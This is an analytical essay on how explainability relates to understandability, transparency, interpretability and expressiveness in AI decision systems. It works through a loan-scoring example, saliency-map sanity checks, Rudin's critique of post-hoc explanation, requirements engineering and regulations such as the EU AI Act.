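Explainability seems to need expressiveness, because a bank that can send only lists of numbers cannot tell an applicant about a rule that combines two features. People make similar claims about understandability, transparency and interpretability. Writing out each claim as an argument makes it easier to see whether the dependence is a fact about systems or comes from how someone defines the terms.

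### Explaining and understanding

The argument that explainability needs understandability runs as follows.

1. To explain some aspect of a system to an audience is to give that audience information that helps it understand that aspect.
2. Information can help an audience understand something only if the audience is able to understand it.
3. Therefore, a system is explainable to an audience, in some respect, only if the audience can come to understand it in that respect.

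The conclusion is modest and follows from the premises. The applicant whom the lender refused at 0 points needs to understand only the aspect of the card she asked about.

Carl Hempel would have rejected the premise that an explanation must be understandable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes his deductive theory as concerned only with logical form, so a derivation of a mammogram's classification could be an explanation even if nobody can follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel had significant reservations about tying explanation closely to understanding, partly because people in his day thought of understanding as a subjective sense, often linked to familiarity. For example, an applicant may feel that a refusal letter makes sense because it resembles other letters she has had, even if it gives the wrong reason.

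That worry is less serious if understanding consists of testable abilities, as Speith and colleagues propose. But these abilities still vary between readers, and Hempel did not want the quality of an explanation to depend on who reads it. He could consistently also think that explanations are meant to produce understanding, because a correct explanation can fail to do so.

The appropriate sense of "explanation" depends on the purpose. A philosopher of science may want to know whether a derivation is correct, regardless of who reads it. A regulator who orders a lender to explain its refusals wants applicants to understand them, and would not accept a printout of a network's weights. If such a rule uses Hempel's sense, it must separately require that the audience can follow the explanation.

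Understandability does not depend on explainability. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, draw on earlier philosophical work to argue that people can have a degree of understanding without an explanation, by grasping how things in some domain are connected. For example, a loan officer who has watched a secret model decide thousands of cases may predict its decisions well without being able to say how. She understands something about the model, although neither she nor any tool can explain it.

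### Whether explaining requires seeing inside

A second argument connects explainability to transparency and interpretability by way of faithfulness.

1. An explanation of a system must be faithful to it.
2. Nobody can give a faithful explanation without having inspected the system's workings or interpreted them, at least in part.
3. Therefore, every explainable system is at least partly transparent or interpretable.

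Gambhir and colleagues write that explainable but uninterpretable models generally do not exist, because people must identify some component or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know about the subject. One of their examples is a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force that involves nearly impossible integrals. Physicists cannot follow all of it, but they can identify how the result scales with the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation lets them explain the result using the underlying theory.

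One definition of explainability is the ability to map *our interpretation of a model* onto existing knowledge. Under this definition, a model must be interpreted before it can be explainable.

A closed model that people study only through its answers, as the consumer group did to explain the lender's locked card, is a harder case. Gambhir and colleagues could reply that the group partly interpreted the card by testing it. They say something similar about a fast substitute for a physics simulation, which scientists can probe with different levels of noise even though its inner workings are opaque. Yet they classify proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because, they say, users have no access to them. Users can question many of these models, which is also a way of probing them. Either probing counts as interpretation and those models are partly interpretable,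 or it doesn't and the locked card is explainable without being interpretable.

The working definition of interpretability covers both a model's parts and how it turns inputs into outputs, so by that definition the group interpreted the card even though it stayed in the drawer. The argument therefore does not show that explainability requires transparency, and it supports a need for interpretability only if the term includes finding patterns in a model's answers.

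Lack of access still limits what people can explain. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) argues that hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model. The consumer group, for example, could not discover the card's point for the address. It could test every kind of applicant because there were only eight. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion, and the group would have to test a sample. If its rule were wrong for one applicant in 1,000, 3,000 randomly chosen tests would have about a 5% chance of missing every error. A sample of this size can therefore show that a rule is nearly always right, but it may miss a rare combination of features.

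### Explanations that ignore the model

Some tools appear to explain a model but produce much the same explanation whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) looked for this fault in methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's prediction. The idea also applies to the lender's card. If someone replaced the card's point values with random numbers and a tool still named the default as the most important feature, the tool could not be getting its answer from the card.

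Adebayo and colleagues ran two kinds of test.

One test replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the highlighted images before and after. A separate version randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests explanation methods on a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A method that depends on the true relation between images and labels should therefore produce a different saliency map for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

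The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score, and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Pictures from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the parameters were randomised. Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Pictures from Guided Backprop also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

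Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, people could still make out the bird in the picture the method produced. But there were changes in which pixels it marked as counting for the prediction and which as counting against it, and a person judging by eye could easily have missed them. When the comparison took these signs into account, the correlation with the original ranking of pixels fell to about zero almost at once.

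Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned how much the tests prove in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that many test images contain a single object in the middle. A random network may respond to that object too, in which case a good method should highlight the same region for the random network and the trained one. They therefore made images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of categories. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both objects for networks without this training.

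Guided Backprop therefore responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method which ignores the model is useless for explaining it. They worry that carefully designed tests may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from mediocre ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the practice of randomising from the top layer down.

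Researchers still use the tests, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats parameter randomisation as a complementary check and reports that one method, SplitLRP, ranked pixels almost identically before and after the parameters in a network's last three layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that users of explanation methods report at least one randomisation test and a separate measure of faithfulness. It adds that a method largely insensitive to a model's parameters should not, by itself, support strong claims about that model's reasoning.

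Sensitivity and faithfulness are separate checks because a method can respond to a model's parameters and still describe the model wrongly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which deals with models of the Earth system, uses "sensitivity" for a method's response to the parameters and "faithfulness" for agreement with the model's input–output behaviour. One way to test faithfulness is to delete the inputs that the explanation calls important and see how much the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists choices that affect the result: the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the correct answer.

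The two kinds of test also need different access to the model. An outsider can run a deletion test on a closed model by submitting altered inputs, but needs access to the parameters to randomise them. Testing the same explanation method on an open network might show that the method is poor, but would not establish that it describes the closed model correctly. Transparency is therefore more important for checking explanations than for producing them.

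### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes face a problem that better tools cannot remove. The argument takes the form of a dilemma.

1. An explanation either matches what the original model computes completely or it does not.
2. If it matches completely, it equals the model, and nobody needs the original.
3. If it does not, it is wrong in some cases, and people who cannot tell which cases these are cannot trust it.
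4. Therefore, a separate explanation of a black box is either redundant or untrustworthy.

If this is right, only a model that people can read directly is properly explainable, so explainability depends heavily on interpretability.

The second premise is plausible for an explanation that covers the whole model. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) likewise treats the model as the most faithful explanation of itself, to check whether measures of faithfulness give a perfect score when they should. But an explanation can match every decision a model makes without being the same computation, as the consumer group's rule does for the card. Rudin could reply that the lender should then replace the card with the rule, which would be good advice for the lender. The consumer group cannot replace the card, so it still needs an explanation of it.

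A statement can also be entirely true without describing the whole model. "Without the default, you would have scored 4 and passed" is correct, but it leaves out much of the card. Markus and colleagues divide faithfulness into *soundness*, or being true to the model, and *completeness*, or giving enough information to work out the output for a given input. Rudin's third premise does not account for explanations that are sound but incomplete.

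Such explanations can still give too little information to help. Rudin gives the example of two highlighted versions of a picture, one showing the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same, so even if they correctly show which part of the picture the network uses, they do not show how the network uses it.

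Rudin's worry about wrong explanations is more serious, although the usual way of counting errors obscures it. Rudin considers an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time and concludes that a tenth of its explanations are wrong. But the lender knows its own decisions, so it can withhold an explanation when the explanation model disagrees with them. Errors are harder to catch when the decisions agree but the reasons differ, as could happen if the lender explained its card with the rule "approve if stable job".

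| Applicant | Card | Simple rule | Is the rule's reason useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, no default | Approves | Approves | It leaves out that a default would have mattered |
| Job and default | Refuses | Approves | No, and the lender can see the mismatch |
| No job, no default | Refuses | Refuses | Yes, because a job would get her the loan |
| No job, but a default | Refuses | Refuses | No, because a job would not be enough |

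The address makes no difference in any row. The rule agrees with the card for six of the eight kinds of applicant, but two of those six would get bad advice. An applicant in the last row might find a stable job, reapply and be refused again. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores may have had the same fault.

Several defenders of post-hoc explanation accept that it is approximate but deny that this makes it worthless. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximations can provide understanding if people keep track of where they depart from the model. It also compares them to interpretable models, which themselves simplify the world. Keeping track of the departures is a good condition, but the comparison does not help a loan applicant much. The card may simplify her finances, but it still decides whether she gets the loan, and a simplified account of the card has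 no part in that decision. Oh and Jin distinguish reliability, which is whether a model's predictions match outcomes in the world, from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model. They add that even perfect scores on both would not show that the model works as the world does.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with highlighted images than with the black box alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. This is good evidence that such images can be useful, but it does not show that they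 are faithful. An image could help a radiologist by drawing attention to a suspicious spot even if the network had relied on something else.

Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Hatherley and colleagues could accept the new name and keep most of their argument, since a summary can also improve decisions. The dilemma is therefore strongest against a simple model presented as giving the reasons for all of a black box's decisions. It does not rule out true statements about single decisions, but someone must be able to check them.

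### Whether a language can state the reason

The argument that explainability needs expressiveness is about the explanation language.

1. To explain a decision is to state the reason for it.
2. Nobody can state a reason in a language that has no way of expressing it.
3. Therefore, a system is explainable only if its explanation language can express its reasons.

An explanation language has to *distinguish* the real reason from the alternatives, but it does not always have to state that reason, because the audience can sometimes infer it. The first premise is therefore too strong, although the bank's "exactly one" rule, which a list of Shapley values cannot express, seems to prove the point. The bank could show an applicant four past decisions: mortgage only, approved; car loan only, approved; both, refused; neither, refused. No single example gives the rule, but together they eliminate the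 other 15 possible rules, and she may well work out the right one herself.

How much expressiveness an explanation needs depends on the system. A list of points is enough for the lender's three-line card because the card only adds points. Examples work for the bank because there are only four kinds of applicant. They would work badly with thirty features, because the applicant would need either a very large number of examples or a language that can state a general rule.

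A more expressive language does not guarantee a better explanation, because people can use it to say too much. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) assesses explanations by their interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for its user and uses vocabulary they understand. It is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Revealing every parameter and operation in a network explains it completely. For ResNet, a popular image classification network, this means revealing about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion operations per image.

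Gilpin and colleagues consider it difficult for an explanation to be both interpretable and complete. For example, DeepRED converts deep networks into decision trees, but the trees that match a network closely can be very large. The researchers recommend judging a method by how complete its explanations are at each level of simplicity, rather than by a single explanation. A lender could apply this by explaining a decision in one sentence and offering the full calculation to anyone who asks. Gilpin and colleagues also think it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

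This trade-off is between completeness and ease of reading, not between expressiveness and ease of reading. Stating the bank's rule as a sentence takes a fairly expressive language, but the sentence is both complete and easy to read. The trade-off becomes unavoidable when the system's behaviour has no short description in any language its audience knows.

### Whether the definitions are circular

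Some dependences may hold only because writers define the terms through one another. Čyras and colleagues define explaining something as giving details or reasons that make it more interpretable to somebody. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms. Combined, these definitions are circular, because explaining something means making it easier to explain. If the terms meant nothing more, "explainability needs interpretability" would be true by definition but wouldn't help anyone build an explainable system.

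This circle comes from combining different authors' definitions. Čyras and colleagues avoid it by defining interpretability through the meaning that someone assigns to a system's components and internal representations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim avoid it by proposing tests. But Markus and colleagues' narrower objection still applies to definitions like Doshi-Velez and Kim's, which depend on the word "understandable" without saying what it means.

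Markus and colleagues try to solve this by listing more specific qualities. They call an explanation interpretable if it is *clear* (it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases) and *parsimonious* (it is compact). This breaks the circle, but it admits explanations that people do not understand. "Refused because X2 = 1" is compact and could be the same for every applicant with a default, yet it means nothing to someone who doesn't know what X2 stands for. Markus and colleagues do say that their terms depend on the user, so they would presumably reject this explanation, but neither of the two qualities rules it out. Tests of what people can do with an explanation come closer to what "understandable" should mean.

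A definition can make one property depend on another even if it isn't circular. Gilpin and colleagues require explainable models to be both interpretable and complete, so every explainable model is interpretable by definition. Similarly, Porcedda calculates explainability by multiplying three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. If the locked card scored 0 for interpretability because nobody outside the lender could see it, its explainability would stay at 0 even with the consumer group's accurate and easily understood rule. The formula is based on a decision about what should count as explainable, and the locked card is a reason to question that decision.

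### The ten pairs

The table below gives cases where one property occurs without the other, based on the working definitions. Expressiveness is a property of the explanation language in some rows and of the kind of model in others.

| Pair | Can one occur without the other? | Tie that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability and understandability | Explainable only: no, for the same audience and aspect, except in Hempel's sense. Understandable only: yes, when an officer can predict a secret model but cannot say how | By definition, in one direction |
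| Explainability and transparency | Yes. Testers can explain a locked card's decisions, and a published network may come with nothing that helps an applicant | Practical: access increases what people can explain and check |
| Explainability and interpretability | Partly. People can explain some decisions of a network whose parts have no known meaning, but they need to make sense of its behaviour. A clearly labelled card may leave nobody able to explain why a default costs four points | By definition for some authors, otherwise practical |
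| Explainability and expressiveness of the explanation language | Yes. A simple list is enough to explain a simple card, and plain English does not help if nobody has discovered a model's rule | Practical: the language must distinguish the real reason from the alternatives |
| Transparency and interpretability | Yes. A published card may use codes without a key, and tests can reveal the meaning of a locked card's behaviour | Practical: access helps people assign and check meanings |
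| Transparency and understandability | Yes. Few people can follow a published network, and people can learn to predict a closed model from examples | Practical, with a trade-off when people see more than they can use |
| Transparency and expressiveness of the model | Yes. A published three-line card is open but limited, and a secret network is the reverse | Trade-off with readable form, but no tie to access |
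| Interpretability and understandability | Yes. Every line of a 400-line card may have a clear meaning although the whole is too long to grasp, and an applicant may understand one decision of a network whose parts have no labels | Practical, or by definition for authors who define one through the other |
| Interpretability and expressiveness of the model | Yes. A labelled three-line card is interpretable but limited, and a large network with unlabelled parts is the reverse | Trade-off, as a tendency with exceptions |
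| Understandability and expressiveness of the explanation language | Yes. A reader may easily follow a plain list of points, and may be lost in a language that can state every operation of a network | Practical when a richer language allows a shorter statement; a trade-off when the richer language is itself harder for the audience to read |

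## From related concepts to joint requirements

A lender ordering a new loan system has to write requirements that a supplier can build to and a tester can check. It could write separate requirements for transparency, understandability and so on, and test each one on its own. That is enough only if a system that passes every test also gives applicants what the lender intended.

Requirements like these are non-functional, which means they concern qualities, such as security, rather than tasks. Engineers cannot directly test whether a system is "secure", so they refine the requirement until they can test it. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) refine a need for more security into a need for more secure logins, and then into a need for two-factor authentication. Security divides into parts fairly well. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*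 (2026) reviews work by Amorndettawin and Senivongse, who listed aspects of security, such as authentication, and wrote a sentence pattern for the requirements on each. Explainability may be harder to divide because it depends both on what a system produces and on how a reader understands it.

*Exploring the means to measure explainability* collects 35 metrics and questionnaires for studies with users, and 22 rules of thumb for expert reviewers. But Chazette and colleagues found no consensus on how best to evaluate explanations. They also distinguish between testing an explanation itself, such as for completeness, and testing its effect on the system, such as whether people find the system easier to use, and an explanation could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

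### What explanations help and harm

Adding explanations to a system can improve some of its other qualities and damage others. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) catalogued these effects from 229 papers published between 1984 and early 2020. They found 104 of the papers by going through journals and conference proceedings in computer science, philosophy and psychology, and 125 by following citations. The researchers each coded the papers independently and settled disagreements together. They kept an effect from the literature only if at least three sources mentioned it.

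They then held a workshop with seven specialists in software requirements. Beforehand, the specialists received four invented scenarios and the list of qualities without the effects, and judged how explainability would influence each quality. The final catalogue has 57 qualities.

| Effect of explainability | Qualities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 36 | Transparency, accountability, debugging, fairness |
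| Only harms | 7 | Development cost, trade secrets, adaptability |
| Can help or harm | 14 | Understandability, accuracy, privacy, security, trust |

In one example, a lender may have to update its explanation module as well as its decision software when lending rules change, which makes the system less adaptable. Explanations can also reduce security by showing people how to game a system, or improve it by helping users understand how the system really protects them.

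Of the five properties, only explainability, transparency and understandability appear in the catalogue. Chazette and colleagues call transparency and understandability foundational because they influence all the other groups of qualities. *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith) lists 30 papers in which explanations help transparency and none in which they harm it. For understandability, it lists 60 papers that report a benefit and three that report harm, with one paper on both lists.

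These numbers show how often researchers mention an effect, not how strong the evidence for it is. The supplementary material lists about 100 papers that say explanations increase trust, but Langer and colleagues found that most of the publications they collected on this subject had not tested the claim. The workshop provides a partial check, but the specialists' agreement was not fully independent. They saw the findings from the literature and then accepted every effect they had not thought of themselves.

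The workshop was more useful for finding negative effects. The specialists alone identified four of the seven qualities that explainability only harms: adaptability, extensibility, real-time capability and complexity (explanations make the software more complex). People who maintain software may notice such effects more readily than people who publish papers about explanations.

The catalogue also covers only the effects of explainability on other qualities, such as transparency. It does not cover whether a system needs transparency to be explainable, and Chazette and colleagues call for research on how other qualities affect explainability. For the lender, the catalogue is most useful as a list of qualities to retest after adding explanations to the system.

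### What an explanation itself needs

Leue and colleagues asked what a system needs in order to be explainable. They derived nine requirements from earlier research and placed explainability above them.

| Requirement | What it demands | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Producibility | Something must be able to produce an explanation | A program that writes letters |
| Understandability | The information must help any typical member of the target group understand | Refused applicants learn why they failed |
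| Presentation | The group must be able to comprehend its form | A letter in a language they read |
| Content | The group must be able to interpret its meaning | "Earlier default" instead of "X2" |
| Correctness | The explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context | The letter agrees with the card and the applicant's file |
| Goodness | The explanation must be correct and measurably help people understand | Tests with applicants |
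| Timing | The system should be able to explain before, during or after an event | Advice before an application, or a letter after a refusal |
| Scope | The system should be able to explain one case or the whole | One refusal, or the whole card |
| Modelability | Someone must be able to model the audience, the context, the system and the explanation | A record of what the card does and who reads the letters |

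Leue and colleagues describe how these requirements depend on each other. Explainability needs producibility and understandability. Understandability needs suitable presentation and content, and is also linked to timing and scope. A good explanation needs correctness and understandability. Models of the system, its context and its users help meet most of the other requirements.

The links come mainly from the wording of definitions. For example, the definition of an explainable system includes a means of producing explanations, so explainability requires producibility. This makes the taxonomy a useful checklist, but it does not show what happens in practice when a system meets one requirement and misses another. The taxonomy has no separate entries for transparency or expressiveness, although modelling a system requires some knowledge of how it works, and a letter cannot give a reason that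 its language cannot express. It does include interpretability, but as a property of an explanation's content rather than of a model.

Two invented scenarios at a road junction illustrate the requirements. In one, Alice is riding to work in a self-driving car when a traffic management system notifies her, before she notices the problem, that roadworks have made another route faster. In the other, Bob is driving an emergency vehicle towards a junction that he cannot see clearly. He asks the system how to get through quickly and safely, and it shows a route and live pictures of the junction on his navigation screen so that he can check the route himself.

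Alice and Bob need information in different forms and at different times. Bob also needs the information to be correct, because a wrong route could cause a crash even if it is easy to understand. Leue and colleagues therefore define an explanation as *provably correct* information that *measurably* contributes to understanding. Bohlender and Köhl had already excluded false information, but the new definition also requires proof and measurement.

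Bob's route may not meet this demanding standard. The route depends on where other vehicles are, which is part of the context, and Leue and colleagues acknowledge that models of a context simplify the world, so they are hard to make completely correct. They also concede that something can be an explanation without meeting the new conditions. The definition therefore works better as a target for good explanations than as a test of whether something is an explanation.

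They also acknowledge that their analysis is qualitative and that they did not search the literature systematically, and they do not claim that their list of requirements is complete. The two scenarios are weak evidence that it is, because the researchers wrote them themselves. Such scenarios can show how the requirements apply but are unlikely to reveal a missing one.

### Official definitions and standards

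Some official texts distinguish between these properties. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards institute NIST published for voluntary use in 2023, separates three of them by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer *what* happened in a system, explainability *how* it made a decision, and interpretability *why* it made the decision and what that means to the user. For the refused applicant, transparency would show that she scored 0, explainability that the card adds points and compares the total with 2, and interpretability that the lender treats her default as a sign that she might not repay. NIST adds that the three properties support each other.

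Other standards divide the questions differently. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to *express* the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand, and says this is meant to answer "why". A supplier's promise of an "explainable" system could therefore mean different things under the two texts. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, covers explainability and interpretability together. It gives guidance on which methods suit which stakeholders' objectives, so the lender would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

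IEEE 7001, which Héder described as a draft, became a standard in 2021. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each audience, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires only documentation, while a higher one requires the system to explain what it just did when asked. The standard's definition of transparency also requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the recipient. A team could therefore publish all its code and still score poorly under the standard.

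The EU's AI Act also ties transparency to its audience. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. If a lender buys a scoring system, the audience is the lender, not the loan applicant. Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms the applicant, she has the right to ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender can answer well only if its supplier has provided information it can interpret.

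The EU's requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit assessment, including Article 13, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and that systems in use before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

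This delay does not directly affect Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections, so lawyers could disagree about whether an applicant can use it before December 2027. The Act may not cover a simple points card anyway, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

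An applicant can already rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote about it in 2023, legal scholars disagreed about whether it contained a right to explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessor actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An assessor that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

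The judgment requires several of the properties together. An account of a procedure that the assessor did not apply would be unfaithful, and an accurate formula that the customer cannot follow would not be intelligible. The Court also connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest an automated decision. This fits the argument by Gyevnar and colleagues that the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability, while research on explainable AI tends to treat it as an end in itself. If the purpose of an explanation is to help people contest a decision, one way to test it is to see whether they can use it to do so.

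### Two specifications for the loan system

Suppose the lender keeps its three-line card and publishes it on its website. A program writes the refusal letters. It compares each applicant with someone who would get the highest possible score, and names the problem that lost her the most points. An applicant loses 4 points for a default, 3 for not having a stable job, and 1 for a recent move.

The lender's first specification tests each property separately.

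| Property | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The website shows the card in use | An auditor compares the published card with the running software |
| Interpretability | Every line has a plain definition | At least nine in ten people apply the definitions correctly to sample cases |
| Expressiveness of the letters | A letter can name any problem, or several at once | A tester fills in the template with every combination |
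| Explainability | Every letter names the problem that cost the applicant the most points | A program compares the letters with the card |
| Understandability | Applicants understand the letter | At least nine in ten readers can say which problem it names and how many points it cost |

The second specification requires only that a refused applicant, using what the lender gives her, can describe a change to her file that would get her the loan. A tester enters the changed file into the real system to see whether it approves her. At least nine in ten people must succeed for each kind of refused applicant.

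The system could pass all five checks in the first specification and fail the second specification. The table below shows what happens if applicants rely on the letter. The address doesn't affect any of these results.

| Refused applicant | Problem named in the letter | Score without that problem | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job and a default | The default | 3 or 4 | Approved |
| No stable job, no default | No stable job | 3 or 4 | Approved |
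| No stable job and a default | The default | 0 or 1 | Refused |

The letter in the last row might read, "An earlier default lowered your score by four points, more than anything else on your file." This is true, and the applicant may understand every word, but she is likely to conclude that she would have got the loan without the default. If the default belongs to somebody else, she may spend weeks having it removed, then reapply and be refused again.

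None of the separate checks covers this conclusion. The program that checks the letters finds nothing false, and the readers correctly repeat what the letter says. The template allows a letter to name both problems, but the program that writes the letters never uses this option. The joint test exposes the fault because it tries the applicant's conclusion from the letter on the card. A few people might find the card on the website and work out the answer themselves, and the test would rightly count them as successes.

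The lender could also catch this fault with a stricter separate check, which requires that fixing everything the letter names would change the decision. The program would then have to tell the last applicant that she needs both a stable job and a file without the default. But to see why "names the biggest problem" is not enough, the lender has to ask what applicants will do with the answer. Writing the right check for explainability therefore requires knowing something about how applicants understand the letters.

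The joint test also has to include applicants who have both problems. If they make up 5% of refused applicants, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of including none. The lender can avoid this by recruiting some applicants of each kind, which is easy with a three-line card but impossible with thirty features.

### The case for separate requirements

Separate requirements make it easier to decide who has to fix a fault. At the lender, one team may run the website, another may define the lines on the card, and an outside company may supply the program that writes the letters. If applicants fail the joint test, the lender can't tell from the result alone which team or company is responsible.

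Guidance on writing requirements also favours a separate requirement for each concept. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) narrows 21 possible qualities of a good explainability requirement to ten, including singularity (a requirement should state only one thing) and verifiability (someone can check whether the system meets it). A requirement that a system be "transparent, interpretable and understandable" fails on singularity, and a supplier that met part of it could argue about whether it had complied.

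Auditors also benefit, because they can compare the website with the running software in minutes, without recruiting anybody, and repeat the check after every update. The joint test can miss faults that this check would catch. For example, if the website showed last year's card, applicants with good letters could still succeed, and the lender might not learn that it was publishing the wrong card.

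Keeping responsibilities apart is harder when someone adds an explanation tool to a finished model. Gyevnar and colleagues ask whether a provider has been careless if its model works properly but the provider chose an unsuitable tool to explain it. Separate requirements would help answer this by recording what the model and the tool each had to do. But Gyevnar and colleagues also argue that the law should treat an AI system and its explanation tool as one unit. An applicant has good reason to agree, because she receives one decision with one explanation.

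These are good arguments for writing the requirements separately, but a joint test can still cover several of them. The lender can give each team its own requirement and run the joint test before launch and after major changes. If the system passes every separate check but fails the joint test, the lender can use what it learns to add a new separate check. In this case, a program could confirm for every letter that fixing the problems it lists would lead to approval, even for kinds of applicant who never took part in a test.
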